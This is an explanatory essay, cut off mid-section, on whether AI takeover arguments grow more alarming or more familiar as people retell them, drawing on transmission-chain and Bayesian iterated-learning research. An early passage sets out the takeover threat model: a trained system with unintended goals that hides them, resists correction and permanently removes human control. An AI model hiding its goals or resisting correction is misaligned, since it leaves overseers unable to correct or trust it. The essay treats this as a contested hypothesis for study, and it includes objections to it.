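# Do AI risk arguments grow more alarming or more familiar when they are retold?

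## How retelling changes a message, and the two predictions

Since 1932, psychologists have studied how messages change as people pass them on, at first with folk tales and drawings and more recently with news of health risks. They have found that people remember and repeat bad news more readily than good news, so a warning should grow more alarming as people retell it. They have also found that people reconstruct what they half remember from what they already know, so an unfamiliar warning should grow more familiar. The argument that AI systems could permanently take control from people is bad news and, to many listeners, unfamiliar, so the two findings lead to different predictions about how it will have changed by the time a tenth person hears it.

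### The transmission chain

A transmission chain is an experiment in which each person receives a message only from the person before and retells it to the next. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised it, and the children's game of telephone works the same way. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, describe the usual procedure. The first participant reads or hears the original material, called the seed message, and recalls it. The second participant receives that recollection and recalls it in turn, and so on. Researchers usually run several chains from the same seed, because one forgetful or imaginative participant can change the message in a single chain. When most of the chains change it in the same way, the cause is more likely something the participants have in common.

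In Bartlett's best-known experiment, English speakers retold "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. Xu and Griffiths (2010) recount in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* that many of the supernatural details disappeared along the chain or were replaced by elements familiar in English culture. Another chain began with an Egyptian hieroglyph that resembles an owl. Each participant drew the previous participant's drawing from memory. The hieroglyph became a plain owl, and the owl became a cat. For that to happen, each drawing needed only to be slightly more cat-like than the last, and the later participants had no owl to check against.

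Bartlett concluded that people's cultural expectations bias what they reconstruct from memory, and that the bias builds up as a text passes from one person to the next. The texts also became much shorter. Participants kept the gist, dropped the detail and rebuilt the rest around what they knew. They retold folk tales more accurately than his other material, and he thought this was because people already know how a folk tale goes.

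Bartlett controlled his materials loosely by modern standards, but later researchers have found the same drift with tighter methods. Mesoudi and Whiten list chains in which stories moved toward gender stereotypes, and others in which descriptions of everyday events grew steadily more abstract. They also cite a 2001 study by Barrett and Nyhof, in which descriptions with a few features that violate common intuitions, such as a living thing with an impossible property, survived retelling better than ordinary descriptions did. Norenzayan and colleagues found in 2006 that too many such features make a story harder to remember. So a strange idea can survive retelling. A machine with goals of its own might be strange enough to be memorable without being too strange, or it might drop out in retelling, as Bartlett's ghosts did.

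The design of the seed determines what a chain can measure. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, wrote short stories in pairs that differed in a single detail. In one pair, a disease breaks out in a hospital, and the source is either contaminated faeces in the toilets or one person touching another. He ran 360 chains of three people each, half with the more striking version and half with the neutral one. Coders checked each retelling for nine to eleven pieces of information from the original. Because only one detail differed within each pair, he could attribute a difference in how much information survived to that detail.

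The method has limits that matter for warnings. Acerbi notes that participants generally cannot choose whether to pass a message on. Outside the laboratory, people decide whether to listen, then understand and remember the message, then decide whether to repeat it. The standard chain covers only the middle step, so it can show how an argument changes among people obliged to retell it, but not how many would have chosen not to repeat it. A second criticism is that real people often learn from several others rather than one, and someone who has heard three versions of an argument can compare them. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, accept this criticism but defend the simple chain because leaving out such complications lets an experiment isolate one cause.

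### A takeover argument and two retellings

A takeover argument is an argument that AI systems more capable than people could pursue goals nobody chose and permanently remove human control. In three plain sentences, it might run:

> Developers cannot fully check what goals a trained AI system has. A system more capable than people could pursue goals nobody wanted and resist correction. People could then lose control permanently.

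The first sentence is the least familiar. Developers train an AI system on data and feedback rather than writing its goals in by hand, so they have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. During training, seeking the coin and seeking that spot had produced the same behaviour. A more capable system could also hide its goals, since one that wanted to disempower people would gain little by announcing it (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026).

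The argument is contested. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also objects that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the degree a catastrophe would require, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. The third sentence matches a standard definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree widely about how likely that is, and some consider it implausible. The three sentences reflect this disagreement modestly, using "could" twice and "fully" once.

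Now suppose the argument has passed through several people. One possible result is a sharpened retelling:

> AI will kill us all within years.

The sharpened retelling changes "could" to "will" and the loss of control to death, and it adds a deadline. Similar versions are already in print. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* puts the danger in the next ten years and attributes the estimate to a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. A reader who forgets the percentage and the researcher will remember something close to the sharpened retelling.

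Another possible result is a flattened one:

> AI will take our jobs.

Here too "could" has become "will", so the speaker sounds more certain than the original did. But most people would find the message less frightening, and the harm has changed to job loss and misuse by people, which are familiar worries to most listeners. The retelling no longer mentions AI having goals that nobody chose, or people permanently losing control of it.

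The two retellings differ in how alarming the message is and in which harm it involves. Either can change without the other, as four invented retellings show.

| | Still about takeover | About a familiar worry |
|---|---|---|
| More alarming than the original | "AI will kill us all within years." | "Terrorists will use AI to wipe out whole cities within years." |
| Less alarming than the original | "AI might be a bit hard to control one day." | "AI will take our jobs." |

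Amplification means that a message becomes more alarming than the seed as people retell it, and attenuation means that it becomes less alarming. Both terms refer only to the first scale. A change of subject is movement on the second scale. Someone who says that AI might be a bit hard to control one day has attenuated the argument but kept its subject. If they talk about terrorists instead, the subject has changed but the message is no less alarming.

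Measuring the first scale is harder than it looks. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran chains about triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial agent, and kept two measurements apart. One was the content of the message, meaning which pieces of information people mentioned. The other was the message signal, the number of negative statements divided by the number of positive and negative statements together:

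σ = n⁻ / (n⁺ + n⁻)

A retelling with six negative statements and two positive ones has a signal of 6/8, or 0.75. This measure works well for triclosan, which has benefits as well as harms, but badly for the takeover argument above, because all three of its sentences are negative and its signal is already 1. "AI will kill us all within years" and "AI will take our jobs" also score 1, since the signal measures how one-sided a message is, not how bad the news is. To tell these retellings apart, an experimenter would need to use a seed that also mentions some reassurance or ask readers to rate how alarming each version is. The second scale needs coders to record which harm each retelling mentions.

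A change of subject in public debate is also weak evidence about memory, because some people change the subject on purpose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and they propose reframing AI risk for that reason. A campaigner may therefore talk about a more familiar risk while still remembering the takeover argument well. A chain experiment can separate forgetting from deliberate change, because the experimenter knows what each participant heard and can instruct them to pass it on faithfully.

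Real arguments about AI risk have more parts for a reteller to drop than a three-sentence message does. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. A conclusion typically rested on four to seven premises, and pessimistic conclusions had slightly more on average than optimistic ones (5.85 versus 5.47). For 76% of conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible relied on the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

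A listener who never hears a premise has to supply one or do without. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require capable systems, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people who deploy the systems where they have the access to do damage. The three-sentence argument has a gap too, because it leaves out the last requirement. A listener who assumes that somebody can always shut the system down will fill the gap with that assumption and is likely to pass on a milder story.

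### Two predictions

The first prediction starts from negativity bias, the tendency to notice, remember, believe or pass on bad news more than equally strong good news. Acerbi gives the usual evolutionary explanation, that attention to bad news helped people avoid danger. In some experiments, including his own chains, a negative detail helped a story survive. The prediction for AI is that *a takeover argument will grow more alarming as people retell it, because each person keeps the frightening parts and drops the reassuring ones*. In the example, the reassuring parts are "could" and "fully", small words that are easy to lose.

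The second prediction starts from the listener's prior, which is what the listener expects before hearing the message, written as probabilities over possible claims or levels of risk. Suppose a man thinks that any given warning about AI has a 60% chance of being about jobs, a 35% chance of being about misuse and a 5% chance of being about machines that escape control. A colleague tells him that experts are worried about AI "taking over". The phrase fits jobs and takeover about equally well and hardly fits misuse, so his prior should lead him to favour jobs by twelve to one. He will mention jobs when he retells the message, and the takeover argument will be lost even though he reasoned sensibly. Xu and Griffiths proved that, under certain assumptions, a long chain of such listeners ends up reflecting the prior they share, whatever message it started with. The prediction for AI is that *a takeover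 argument will turn into whatever its listeners already expect to hear about AI, which for most of them is a familiar worry*.

The first prediction concerns only alarm, whatever the subject. The second concerns both alarm and subject, and under it alarm can rise or fall depending on how worried the listeners were to begin with.

### Whether anyone has run the experiment

Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web found no published chain experiment that used an AI risk argument as its seed, though they could have missed one reported only on a discussion forum. The triclosan chains of Moussaïd and colleagues are the closest match among experiments in which people retell a risk to one another. Some recent chains involve AI as a participant rather than as the topic. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had language models do the retelling, and their first study began with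 an invented news story about library renovations. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) uses creative stories in chains that mix people with AI systems.

Studies that present AI risk arguments to people tend to stop at the first listener. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, taken before and after the discussion, and notes that little work has examined how audiences update on such arguments. The University of Zurich describes research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people exposed to apocalyptic warnings about AI remained aware of its present harms. Both studies bear on what people believe after hearing the argument, but neither recorded what they then told others.

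Some writers have applied the first prediction to AI anyway. Bracanović (2026), in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, argues that people spread morally charged claims about AI further than the risks of existing systems warrant, partly because humans evolved to readily notice threats and tell others about them. His evidence is counts of search results and publications, which show how much people write about a danger but not whether any message changed when it was retold. He grants that, without specific empirical studies, his case is indirect and circumstantial.

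## The case that retelling sharpens alarm

Bracanović had only indirect evidence that people exaggerate the dangers of AI as they pass them on. Psychologists studying other subjects have better evidence, because they have followed messages from person to person and seen the share of bad news rise. The boldest version of the case is that this happens whatever the listeners expected, so even someone who has always thought AI harmless would pass on a slightly more frightening message than they heard.

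A preference for bad news can act at three stages. Listeners may remember the bad parts of a message better than the rest, believe them more readily, or choose to pass them on and leave other parts out. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, instead divides the process into listening, remembering and repeating, and treats readier belief as one reason people might choose to listen to a warning. Most experiments cover a single stage, but a bias at one stage can disappear at another. For example, someone may remember a warning word for word but not want to repeat it.

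The bias doesn't have to be large. Suppose a message begins with ten alarming and ten reassuring statements, and that at each retelling an alarming statement has a 90% chance of surviving and a reassuring one a 70% chance. (These rates are invented.) After n retellings, the expected numbers are 10 × 0.9ⁿ and 10 × 0.7ⁿ. After four retellings, about 6.6 alarming statements and 2.4 reassuring ones remain, and the message signal has risen from 0.5 to about 0.73. After ten, the numbers are 3.5 and 0.3, and the signal is about 0.93. The message has lost most of its alarming statements by then, but it has lost almost all of its reassuring ones. If the two survival rates are the same for every listener, this will happen among optimists as well as pessimists.

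### Why people might believe warnings too easily

People learn much of what they know about danger from others, often with no safe way to check it. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, argue that wrongly dismissing a warning is generally worse than wrongly believing one. Someone who ignores a true warning that a berry is poisonous may die, while someone who believes a false one misses a snack. Tips about benefits have no such general imbalance. Ignoring a true tip about good hunting means missing a meal, following a false one wastes a day, and either could be worse. Natural selection should therefore have made people quicker to believe warnings than tips about benefits. The researchers compare this to a smoke detector, which ought to go off at burnt toast because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fire.

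The reasoning fits in one line. Let p be the probability that a warning is true, M the cost of ignoring a true warning and F the cost of heeding a false one. Heeding the warning is cheaper on average when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If ignoring a true warning does 99 times as much harm as heeding a false one, a warning is worth heeding when it has more than a 1% chance of being true. So a listener who thinks a warning is probably false can still have good reason to act on it, which is how the bias could affect sceptics. Ignoring a true warning about a permanent loss of human control would do enormous harm.

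But the formula only justifies taking precautions. It is no reason to think the warning is more likely to be true, just as buying a smoke detector is no reason to think the house is on fire. Fessler and colleagues also have to claim that people evolved to believe warnings more readily, as well as to act on them.

To test it, they picked ten facts that they could present as either a hazard or a benefit. For example, the statement that an activity harms some percentage of people can be reworded to say that the rest enjoy its benefits unharmed. Each participant saw one version of each fact, mixed with filler items, and rated how true it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. Among 202 American internet users, hazard statements averaged 4.74 and benefit statements 4.34. In a repeat with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16.

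The gap is modest, a little over half a standard deviation, but prior knowledge can't easily explain it because both versions state the same fact. This is the best evidence that the bias doesn't depend on what people already think about a subject. Participants who saw the world as dangerous tended to show a larger gap, but the association was weak (a coefficient of 0.08).

An estimate about AI can also take either form: "There is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI" or "There is a 90% chance that people will keep control of AI" (the figures are invented). If the result also applies to AI, listeners will find the first statement easier to believe.

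Fessler and colleagues then looked for the same imbalance in stories that many people had already retold. Seven coders judged 220 popular urban legends and found hazards about three times as often as benefits. In 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, hazards appeared about one and a half times as often as benefits. This pattern could have arisen because people believe claims about danger more readily or because they remember them better, and the researchers say they can't tell how much each contributed.

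### Remembering the bad parts

In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) had 368 participants, in 92 chains of four, retell a story containing good, bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived better than the good ones. Participants also interpreted the ambiguous events more and more negatively as the story moved down the chain, and the two tendencies went together.

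The ambiguous events matter more for amplification than the bad ones. Remembering a bad event only keeps a story as alarming as it was, but interpreting an ambiguous one as bad adds bad news that the original didn't contain. Suppose a story mentions that a woman's doctor phoned her after a test. If the next person says she got bad news from her doctor, everyone further down the chain will hear about an illness.

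The researchers expected anxious people to pass on more bad news, so they showed participants videos that either raised or lowered their anxiety. The change in anxiety made no difference. If this holds for AI, a takeover argument could become more frightening as it is retold, even among people who aren't anxious.

In *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion of the experiment at Cognition and Culture, Thomas Müller noted that it had no neutral group to compare with the anxious and calm ones. Piers Kelly asked what would have happened if participants had been told that the story was true. A plot needs problems, so people have more reason to keep them when retelling fiction than when retelling a true account, which can be dull. Kelly's question raises a fair objection to using the result to predict how people pass on warnings. The objection applies less to chains that start from factual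 articles, such as the triclosan chains of Moussaïd and colleagues, where messages also became more negative.

Negative content can also influence what people pass on more than the speaker's prestige does. Stubbersfield reports this result from *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021), which used a creation story and speakers with high-prestige or low-prestige regional accents. He also cites several studies in which older adults remembered positive material better, so the survival rates in the calculation above probably differ between people.

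### Takeover as a dread risk

People fear some dangers more than others that kill as many. A dread risk is one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic, such as a nuclear accident. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, asked whether messages about a dread risk become more negative when retold than messages about a milder risk. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words in all, covering both the benefits and the dangers. That person wrote a message for the second, who wrote one for the third, and so on through eight positions. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches.

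Averaged over all positions, 74% of the positive and negative statements in the nuclear messages were negative, compared with 65% in the food additive messages. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the others. When the balanced articles were shown again at the sixth position of the nuclear chains, participants there still wrote significantly more negative messages than those at the start.

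Jagiello and Hills's experiment suggests that the nuclear messages were more negative on average and became more negative as people passed them on, but it doesn't establish that dread speeds up amplification. *Information Proliferation* (Hills, 2018) describes the amplification as "substantially larger" for nuclear power, but when Jagiello and Hills tested directly whether the pattern along the chain differed between the two topics, they found no significant difference (p = 0.622). A rise can be significant for one topic and not for the other even when the two rises are similar, and with only seven chains per topic the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. Their tests also treated the 154 messages as independent, although most participants had read the previous person's message, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

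The experiment offers some support for the idea that the message matters more than people's prior views. In a regression that also controlled for prior knowledge, a message that was ten percentage points more negative led the next person to write one about 5.7 points more negative. People who had considered the topic ten points more dangerous beforehand wrote messages only about 1.9 points more negative. Participants also rated their topic as more dangerous after taking part, by an average of 13 points out of 100, with about the same increase for food additives and nuclear energy.

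A takeover argument has most of the features of a dread risk:

- **Uncontrollable.** The argument's conclusion is that people lose control and can't get it back.
- **Involuntary.** A few companies build the most capable systems, and everyone else would bear the consequences without having agreed to them.
- **Catastrophic.** The loss would affect everyone, and it would be permanent.
- **Fatal.** This depends on the version. The three-sentence argument never mentions death. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes several outcomes that loss of control could lead to, including human extinction and the lasting disempowerment of people who are still alive.

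*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports that catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences consistently went together in people's ratings of risks, while lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate group for half of the risks. A takeover argument that dwells on control and doesn't mention death may therefore cause less dread than its subject suggests. Someone who retells it as "AI will kill us all" adds the missing mention of death.

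Some people already describe AI in these terms without prompting. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) includes user posts that compare humans to livestock and express worry about systems "far smarter than us". But another user feared losing control after repeatedly failing to reach a human, which is very different from fearing an AI takeover.

The comparison with nuclear energy is also imperfect because nobody can point to an AI takeover that has already happened. Anyone who has heard of Chernobyl can add it to a message about nuclear energy, and Jagiello and Hills' coding guide includes "Remember Chernobyl?" among its negative statements. Jagiello and Hills note that people had discussed both of their topics widely before the experiment, and they suggest using invented risks in future to avoid this.

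### Choosing what to pass on

Blaine and Boyer (2018), in *Origins of sinister rumors*, took memory out of the task and let people choose what to pass on. According to a summary of the study by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), participants read a short description of a product such as hair dye or running shoes. Two of its sentences described a threat, two described some other drawback, and four were neutral. A group of 25 people each chose seven of the eight sentences to share, the next 25 chose six, and so on for five rounds. Threats survived better than the other drawbacks and much better than the neutral sentences. They still survived best when they were described as rare or given a probability of 2%.

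When asked what they would like to know more about, participants chose the unlikely threats 63% of the time, compared with 38% for other negative information and 34% for highly likely benefits. Blaine and Boyer concluded that people prefer information about threats in particular, and that a general preference for bad or emotional news doesn't explain this. The 2% result matters most for a takeover argument, because many listeners will think takeover very unlikely.

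In five experiments reported in *Threat-related information suggests competence*, Boyer and Parren asked participants which of two sources was more knowledgeable when only one had mentioned a danger. The results suggest that mentioning danger makes a source seem more competent, so people may have something to gain by doing it.

However, Blaine and Boyer's participants had to pass something on. In ordinary life people can choose to say nothing, and the evidence for the bias is much weaker when they have that choice. Acerbi studied both situations with the same paired stories. Besides running the retelling chains, he asked another 1,200 people whether they would share the stories, either anonymously on a large social network or with friends. The table compares the results for the version with the striking detail and the neutral version.

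| Striking detail | Retelling from memory | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Did better | Did better | Did better |
| Threat-related | Did better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Disgusting | No clear difference | Did worse | No clear difference |

So negative content had an advantage in both tasks, but a threat helped only when people had to retell the story from memory. Acerbi had scored how much of the whole story survived, and when he scored only the detail that differed between the two versions, the advantage for threats disappeared. Helping people remember other details, such as the name of a hospital, doesn't make a story more alarming. The advantage for negative content held under both ways of scoring.

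One reply is that reposting an article leaves its wording unchanged, so a sharing experiment can show which messages spread but not whether they grew more alarming on the way. Amplification requires someone to put the message in their own words, and Acerbi found more of an effect in the task where people did that. His sharing task was also hypothetical. He used only one pair of stories for each kind of detail, so the lack of an effect for threats may reflect that particular story more than threats in general.

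This doesn't fully support the case, because a more alarming retelling won't spread if nobody wants to repeat it. In experiments by Van Leeuwen, Parren, Boyer and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Choose-to-Transmit Decisions*, people more often chose to pass on positive, calm stories than negative, exciting ones about threats and social interactions. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) reports a similar pattern for news posts in six countries.

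Whether the receiver is present seems to explain some of the disagreement. Stubbersfield describes a 2021 experiment by Fay and colleagues in which negative content had an advantage when the receiver was absent, but none when the receiver was present. People want to make a good impression, and bad news can spoil it. In longer relationships they care more about being useful and honest, and the preference for bad news returns. Stubbersfield also cites some evidence from outside the laboratory. In a 1991 study, researchers started positive and negative rumours on an American college campus, and the negative ones spread further.

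The case that retelling sharpens alarm is strongest for what people remember and believe, and weakest for whether they speak at all. A takeover argument might therefore grow more alarming among the people who repeat it, while many others who heard it keep quiet.

### What the case predicts for the takeover argument

The three-sentence takeover argument doesn't fit this theory well. Balanced articles about nuclear energy can become more negative when people forget the benefits, but the takeover argument doesn't mention any. People may well drop "could" and "fully" when they retell it, but none of these experiments directly measured whether people drop such words. Blaine and Boyer's participants passed on whole sentences, so any mention of a 2% chance stayed with the threat.

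The ambiguous events in Bebbington and colleagues' story are a better guide. "People could then lose control permanently" leaves open what happens to people afterwards. Listeners might imagine a comfortable life managed by machines, or they might imagine extinction. If people tend to resolve ambiguity negatively, more and more retellings should mention death. The deadline in "AI will kill us all within years" could arise the same way, since the original gives no date and a near one is worse than a distant one.

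The sentence about developers being unable to check a system's goals is the most likely to disappear, because it explains the danger but isn't very frightening by itself. A listener at the end of the chain may then hear that AI will kill everyone without hearing why it would, which makes the claim harder to judge.

The theory predicts that retellings will rate higher on the scale of alarm than the seed. Its prediction about subject is looser, because a preference for frightening content doesn't require people to keep talking about takeover. "AI will kill us all within years" fits the theory, and so does "Terrorists will use AI to wipe out whole cities within years." "AI will take our jobs" fits badly, unless listeners find unemployment more frightening than losing control to machines. According to ACSH, Blaine and Boyer studied only physical dangers, so their results give no reason to expect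 people to replace death with job loss when they retell the argument.

The strongest version of this claim is that the bias works whatever listeners expect. An experimenter could test it by running chains in which everyone starts out thinking AI is safe. If the claim is right, their messages should also end up more alarming than the seed.

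## The case that retelling pulls messages toward what listeners expect

If listeners' expectations decide the outcome, a message passed along a chain of people who all think AI is safe should end up milder than the original. This reasoning comes from the study of language. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, modelled what happens to a language when each generation learns it from the one before. In this process, called iterated learning, each person infers something from a previous learner's output and produces the input for the next.

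Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under certain assumptions, the languages spoken late in a long chain of learners depend only on the learners' prior expectations. Xu and Griffiths later extended this result, called convergence to the prior, to memory. The proof isn't specific to language, so the same reasoning can apply to a warning about AI.

### What one listener should conclude

Suppose there are only two claims about AI, "AI takes control" and "people lose jobs". Before hearing anything, every listener gives the takeover claim a 10% chance of being right and the jobs claim 90%. Messages are imperfect. A message conveys the teller's claim correctly 80% of the time, and the other 20% of the time it comes across as the other claim. (All these numbers are invented.)

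Bayes' rule gives the belief a listener should have after hearing a message:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a claim and d is the message. P(h) is the prior, and P(d | h) is the chance that someone who believes h produces that message. P(d) is the chance of hearing the message from anyone. The posterior, P(h | d), is the listener's belief in h after taking the message into account.

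If 1,000 tellers hold beliefs that match the prior, 100 believe the takeover claim and 900 believe the jobs claim. The 100 produce 80 messages about takeover, and the 900 produce another 180 by mistake. Of these 260 takeover messages, only 80, or 31%, come from people who believe the takeover claim. Of the 740 messages about jobs, 20 come from those people, or about 3%.

So a listener who hears a takeover message should still think the jobs claim is more than twice as likely. This is correct given the prior, though it may look stubborn. A doctor reasons the same way when a fairly reliable test comes back positive for a rare disease.

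The listener now has to choose a claim to pass on. Two years later, Griffiths and Kalish's *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents* analyzed more fully how listeners might do this. Its simplest assumption is that listeners sample from the posterior, so someone who gives the takeover claim a 31% probability adopts it 31% of the time. Psychologists often find that people's choices match probabilities in this way. The result for messages is the same if listeners keep both claims in mind and talk about each in proportion to how likely they think it is.

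Suppose the first teller believes the takeover claim. There is an 80% chance that the message comes across correctly and a 20% chance that it comes across as a message about jobs. The chance that the listener ends up believing the takeover claim is therefore:

0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.03 ≈ 0.25

One retelling has cut the chance from certainty to 25%.

### Why the chain ends at the prior

Each listener becomes the next teller, and what the next listener believes depends only on that teller, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. To follow it further, we need only the chance that someone who hears from a believer in the jobs claim comes away believing in takeover, which is about 8% by the same calculation.

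After two retellings, the chance of believing the takeover claim is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.08, or about 13%. After three it is just over 10%, and it stays there. The general formula for this example is:

pₙ = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.168ⁿ

The 0.168 is the gap between the 25% and the 8% before rounding, and it measures how much the teller's belief affects the listener's. Each retelling removes about five-sixths of the seed's remaining influence.

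The share of people who believe the takeover claim settles at 10% because retelling no longer changes it at that point. In another group of 1,000 people, 100 again believe the takeover claim and 900 believe the jobs claim, and each tells one new listener. About 25 of the first group's listeners come to believe the takeover claim, as do about 75 of the second group's, which makes 100 again. The general proof works the same way. When tellers' beliefs match the prior, the posterior gives the exact proportion of each belief among the tellers who send a given message, so listeners who sample from it reproduce the tellers' mix of beliefs.

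Griffiths and Kalish also offer an intuitive explanation. The seed is a single piece of information that enters the chain once, while the prior affects every listener.

A chain that starts with a believer in the jobs claim also ends at 10%, up from 8% after the first retelling, so the 10% isn't a surviving fraction of the original argument. Late in either chain, three-quarters of the people who believe in takeover misunderstood someone who believed the jobs claim.

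The proof assumes that all listeners share the same prior (a later section considers what happens when they don't) and know how reliable messages are. It also assumes that retelling can eventually turn any claim into any other. This would not hold if every message were perfectly clear, because listeners would always recover the teller's claim and the takeover claim would never change.

Having only one teller per listener matters less. Griffiths and Kalish showed that the share of people who believe each claim also converges to the prior in a very large population where each person learns from someone chosen at random.

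However, this population result assumes that what people believe doesn't affect how likely others are to learn from them. The case that retelling sharpens alarm rests on the opposite assumption, that people prefer to pass on threats. Griffiths and Kalish acknowledge that such selection could easily disrupt their result, and their population equation implies that it matters much more when listeners understand what they are told. If believers in takeover speak twice as often as believers in the jobs claim, the long-run share who believe in takeover rises from 10% to only 12% when messages are 80% accurate, but to 36% when they are 95% accurate.

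### Listeners who choose the likeliest claim

Many people would say it is more rational to adopt the most likely claim than to sample. With 80% accuracy, a listener who hears a takeover message still gives the jobs claim a 69% probability, so they adopt the jobs claim, as does a listener who hears a jobs message. The takeover claim therefore disappears at the first step and never returns, whereas it would keep a 10% share if listeners sampled.

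With 95% accuracy, the posterior for takeover after a takeover message is 68%, so listeners believe whatever they hear. Errors are then equally common in both directions, and in the long run each claim has a 50% share, whatever the prior or the first teller's claim. The table shows the chance that a listener believes the takeover claim when the first teller does.

| Listeners and messages | After 1 retelling | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
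|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, 80% accurate | 25% | 13% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Sample, 95% accurate | 64% | 43% | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| Choose likeliest, 80% accurate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose likeliest, 95% accurate | 95% | 91% | 80% | 67% | 50% |

In this example, listeners who choose the most likely claim follow the message if accuracy is above 90% and ignore it if accuracy is below 90%. That threshold equals the prior for the jobs claim.

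Real messages are often ambiguous, like the colleague's remark about AI "taking over", so the takeover argument can lose ground even when people usually speak clearly. Suppose one message in five fits both claims equally well and the rest are 95% accurate. A listener who chooses the more likely claim will always take an ambiguous message to be about jobs. The long-run share for takeover then falls from 50% to 14%. The result would be the same if listeners initially gave the jobs claim only a 51% probability, because only which claim they lean toward matters.

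Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* that chains of such learners can greatly magnify a slight preference. They simulated simple languages with four meanings and four classes of expression, and gave learners a mild preference for regular languages, in which all the meanings belong to the same class. Before hearing any examples, a learner considered a given fully regular language about 1.7 times as likely as a given fully irregular one. When each learner heard ten examples, the regular language became more than 4,000 times as common as the irregular one in the long run. Learners initially gave fully regular languages a combined probability of about 2%, but these languages made up 58% of the outcome with ten examples per learner and 84% with three.

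If people behave like this, a population that only slightly expects AI warnings to be about jobs could end up passing on almost no other kind. Researchers haven't settled which rule describes people best. Smith and Kirby, in *Natural Selection for Communication Favours the Cultural Evolution of Linguistic Structure*, treat the 2005 result and a 2007 model by Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths as rival accounts of how learners' biases relate to the structure of language. In a later review of experiments, *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (2017), Smith, Perfors and colleagues conclude that the relationship isn't straightforward, partly because weak biases can build up over repeated transmission.

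### Degrees of alarm

The two-claim example covers a change of subject. A message can also keep its subject and become more or less alarming, which calls for a scale instead of a choice between claims. Xu and Griffiths worked out this version for quantities that people reconstruct from memory. If a listener hears the value x, the expected value of their retelling is:

(1 − λ)μ₀ + λx, where λ = 1 / (1 + σₓ²/σ₀²)

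Suppose x is how alarming the message is on a scale from 0 to 100. The other symbols then mean the following:

- **μ₀** is the level of alarm that listeners expect on average before they hear the message.
- **σ₀²** is the variance of the prior, meaning how unsure listeners are about that expectation. A firm prior has a small variance.
- **σₓ²** is the noise in the message, meaning how far what someone takes in tends to differ from what the teller had in mind.
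- **λ** is the weight that listeners give to the message. It lies between 0 and 1, and the prior gets the rest.

If listeners expect an alarm level of 30, and both standard deviations (σₓ and σ₀) are 10, then λ is 0.5. Each retelling closes half the remaining distance to 30 on average, so a message at 90 becomes 60, then 45, then 37.5. If the noise doubles to 20, λ falls to 0.2 and the message drops from 90 to 42 in one step. Halving the prior's standard deviation to 5 has the same effect, because λ depends only on their ratio. The chain converges faster in both cases because listeners have less reason to change their minds when the message is noisy or their prior is firm.

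The formula doesn't favour mild messages. Among the same listeners, a message that starts at 10 rises to 20 and then 25.

Xu and Griffiths's version also covers people who repeat an argument without believing it. The prior then concerns what the listener expects to hear, which can differ from what they think is true. A sceptic who has read dozens of takeover warnings might find the claim absurd but recognise it immediately, while someone with no opinion might never have come across it and think they heard something about jobs instead. Researchers who ask people only whether they believe in takeover could therefore mispredict how well those people will remember an argument for it.

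### Fish widths and sloping lines

Xu and Griffiths tested the formula with drawings of fish. They told Berkeley students they would be working at a fish farm, and trained them to recognise its fish by width. The farm's fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Each student then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another until it seemed to match. The next student saw the fish the previous student had produced, and so on through 18 students in each group. Both groups began with the same 120 widths.

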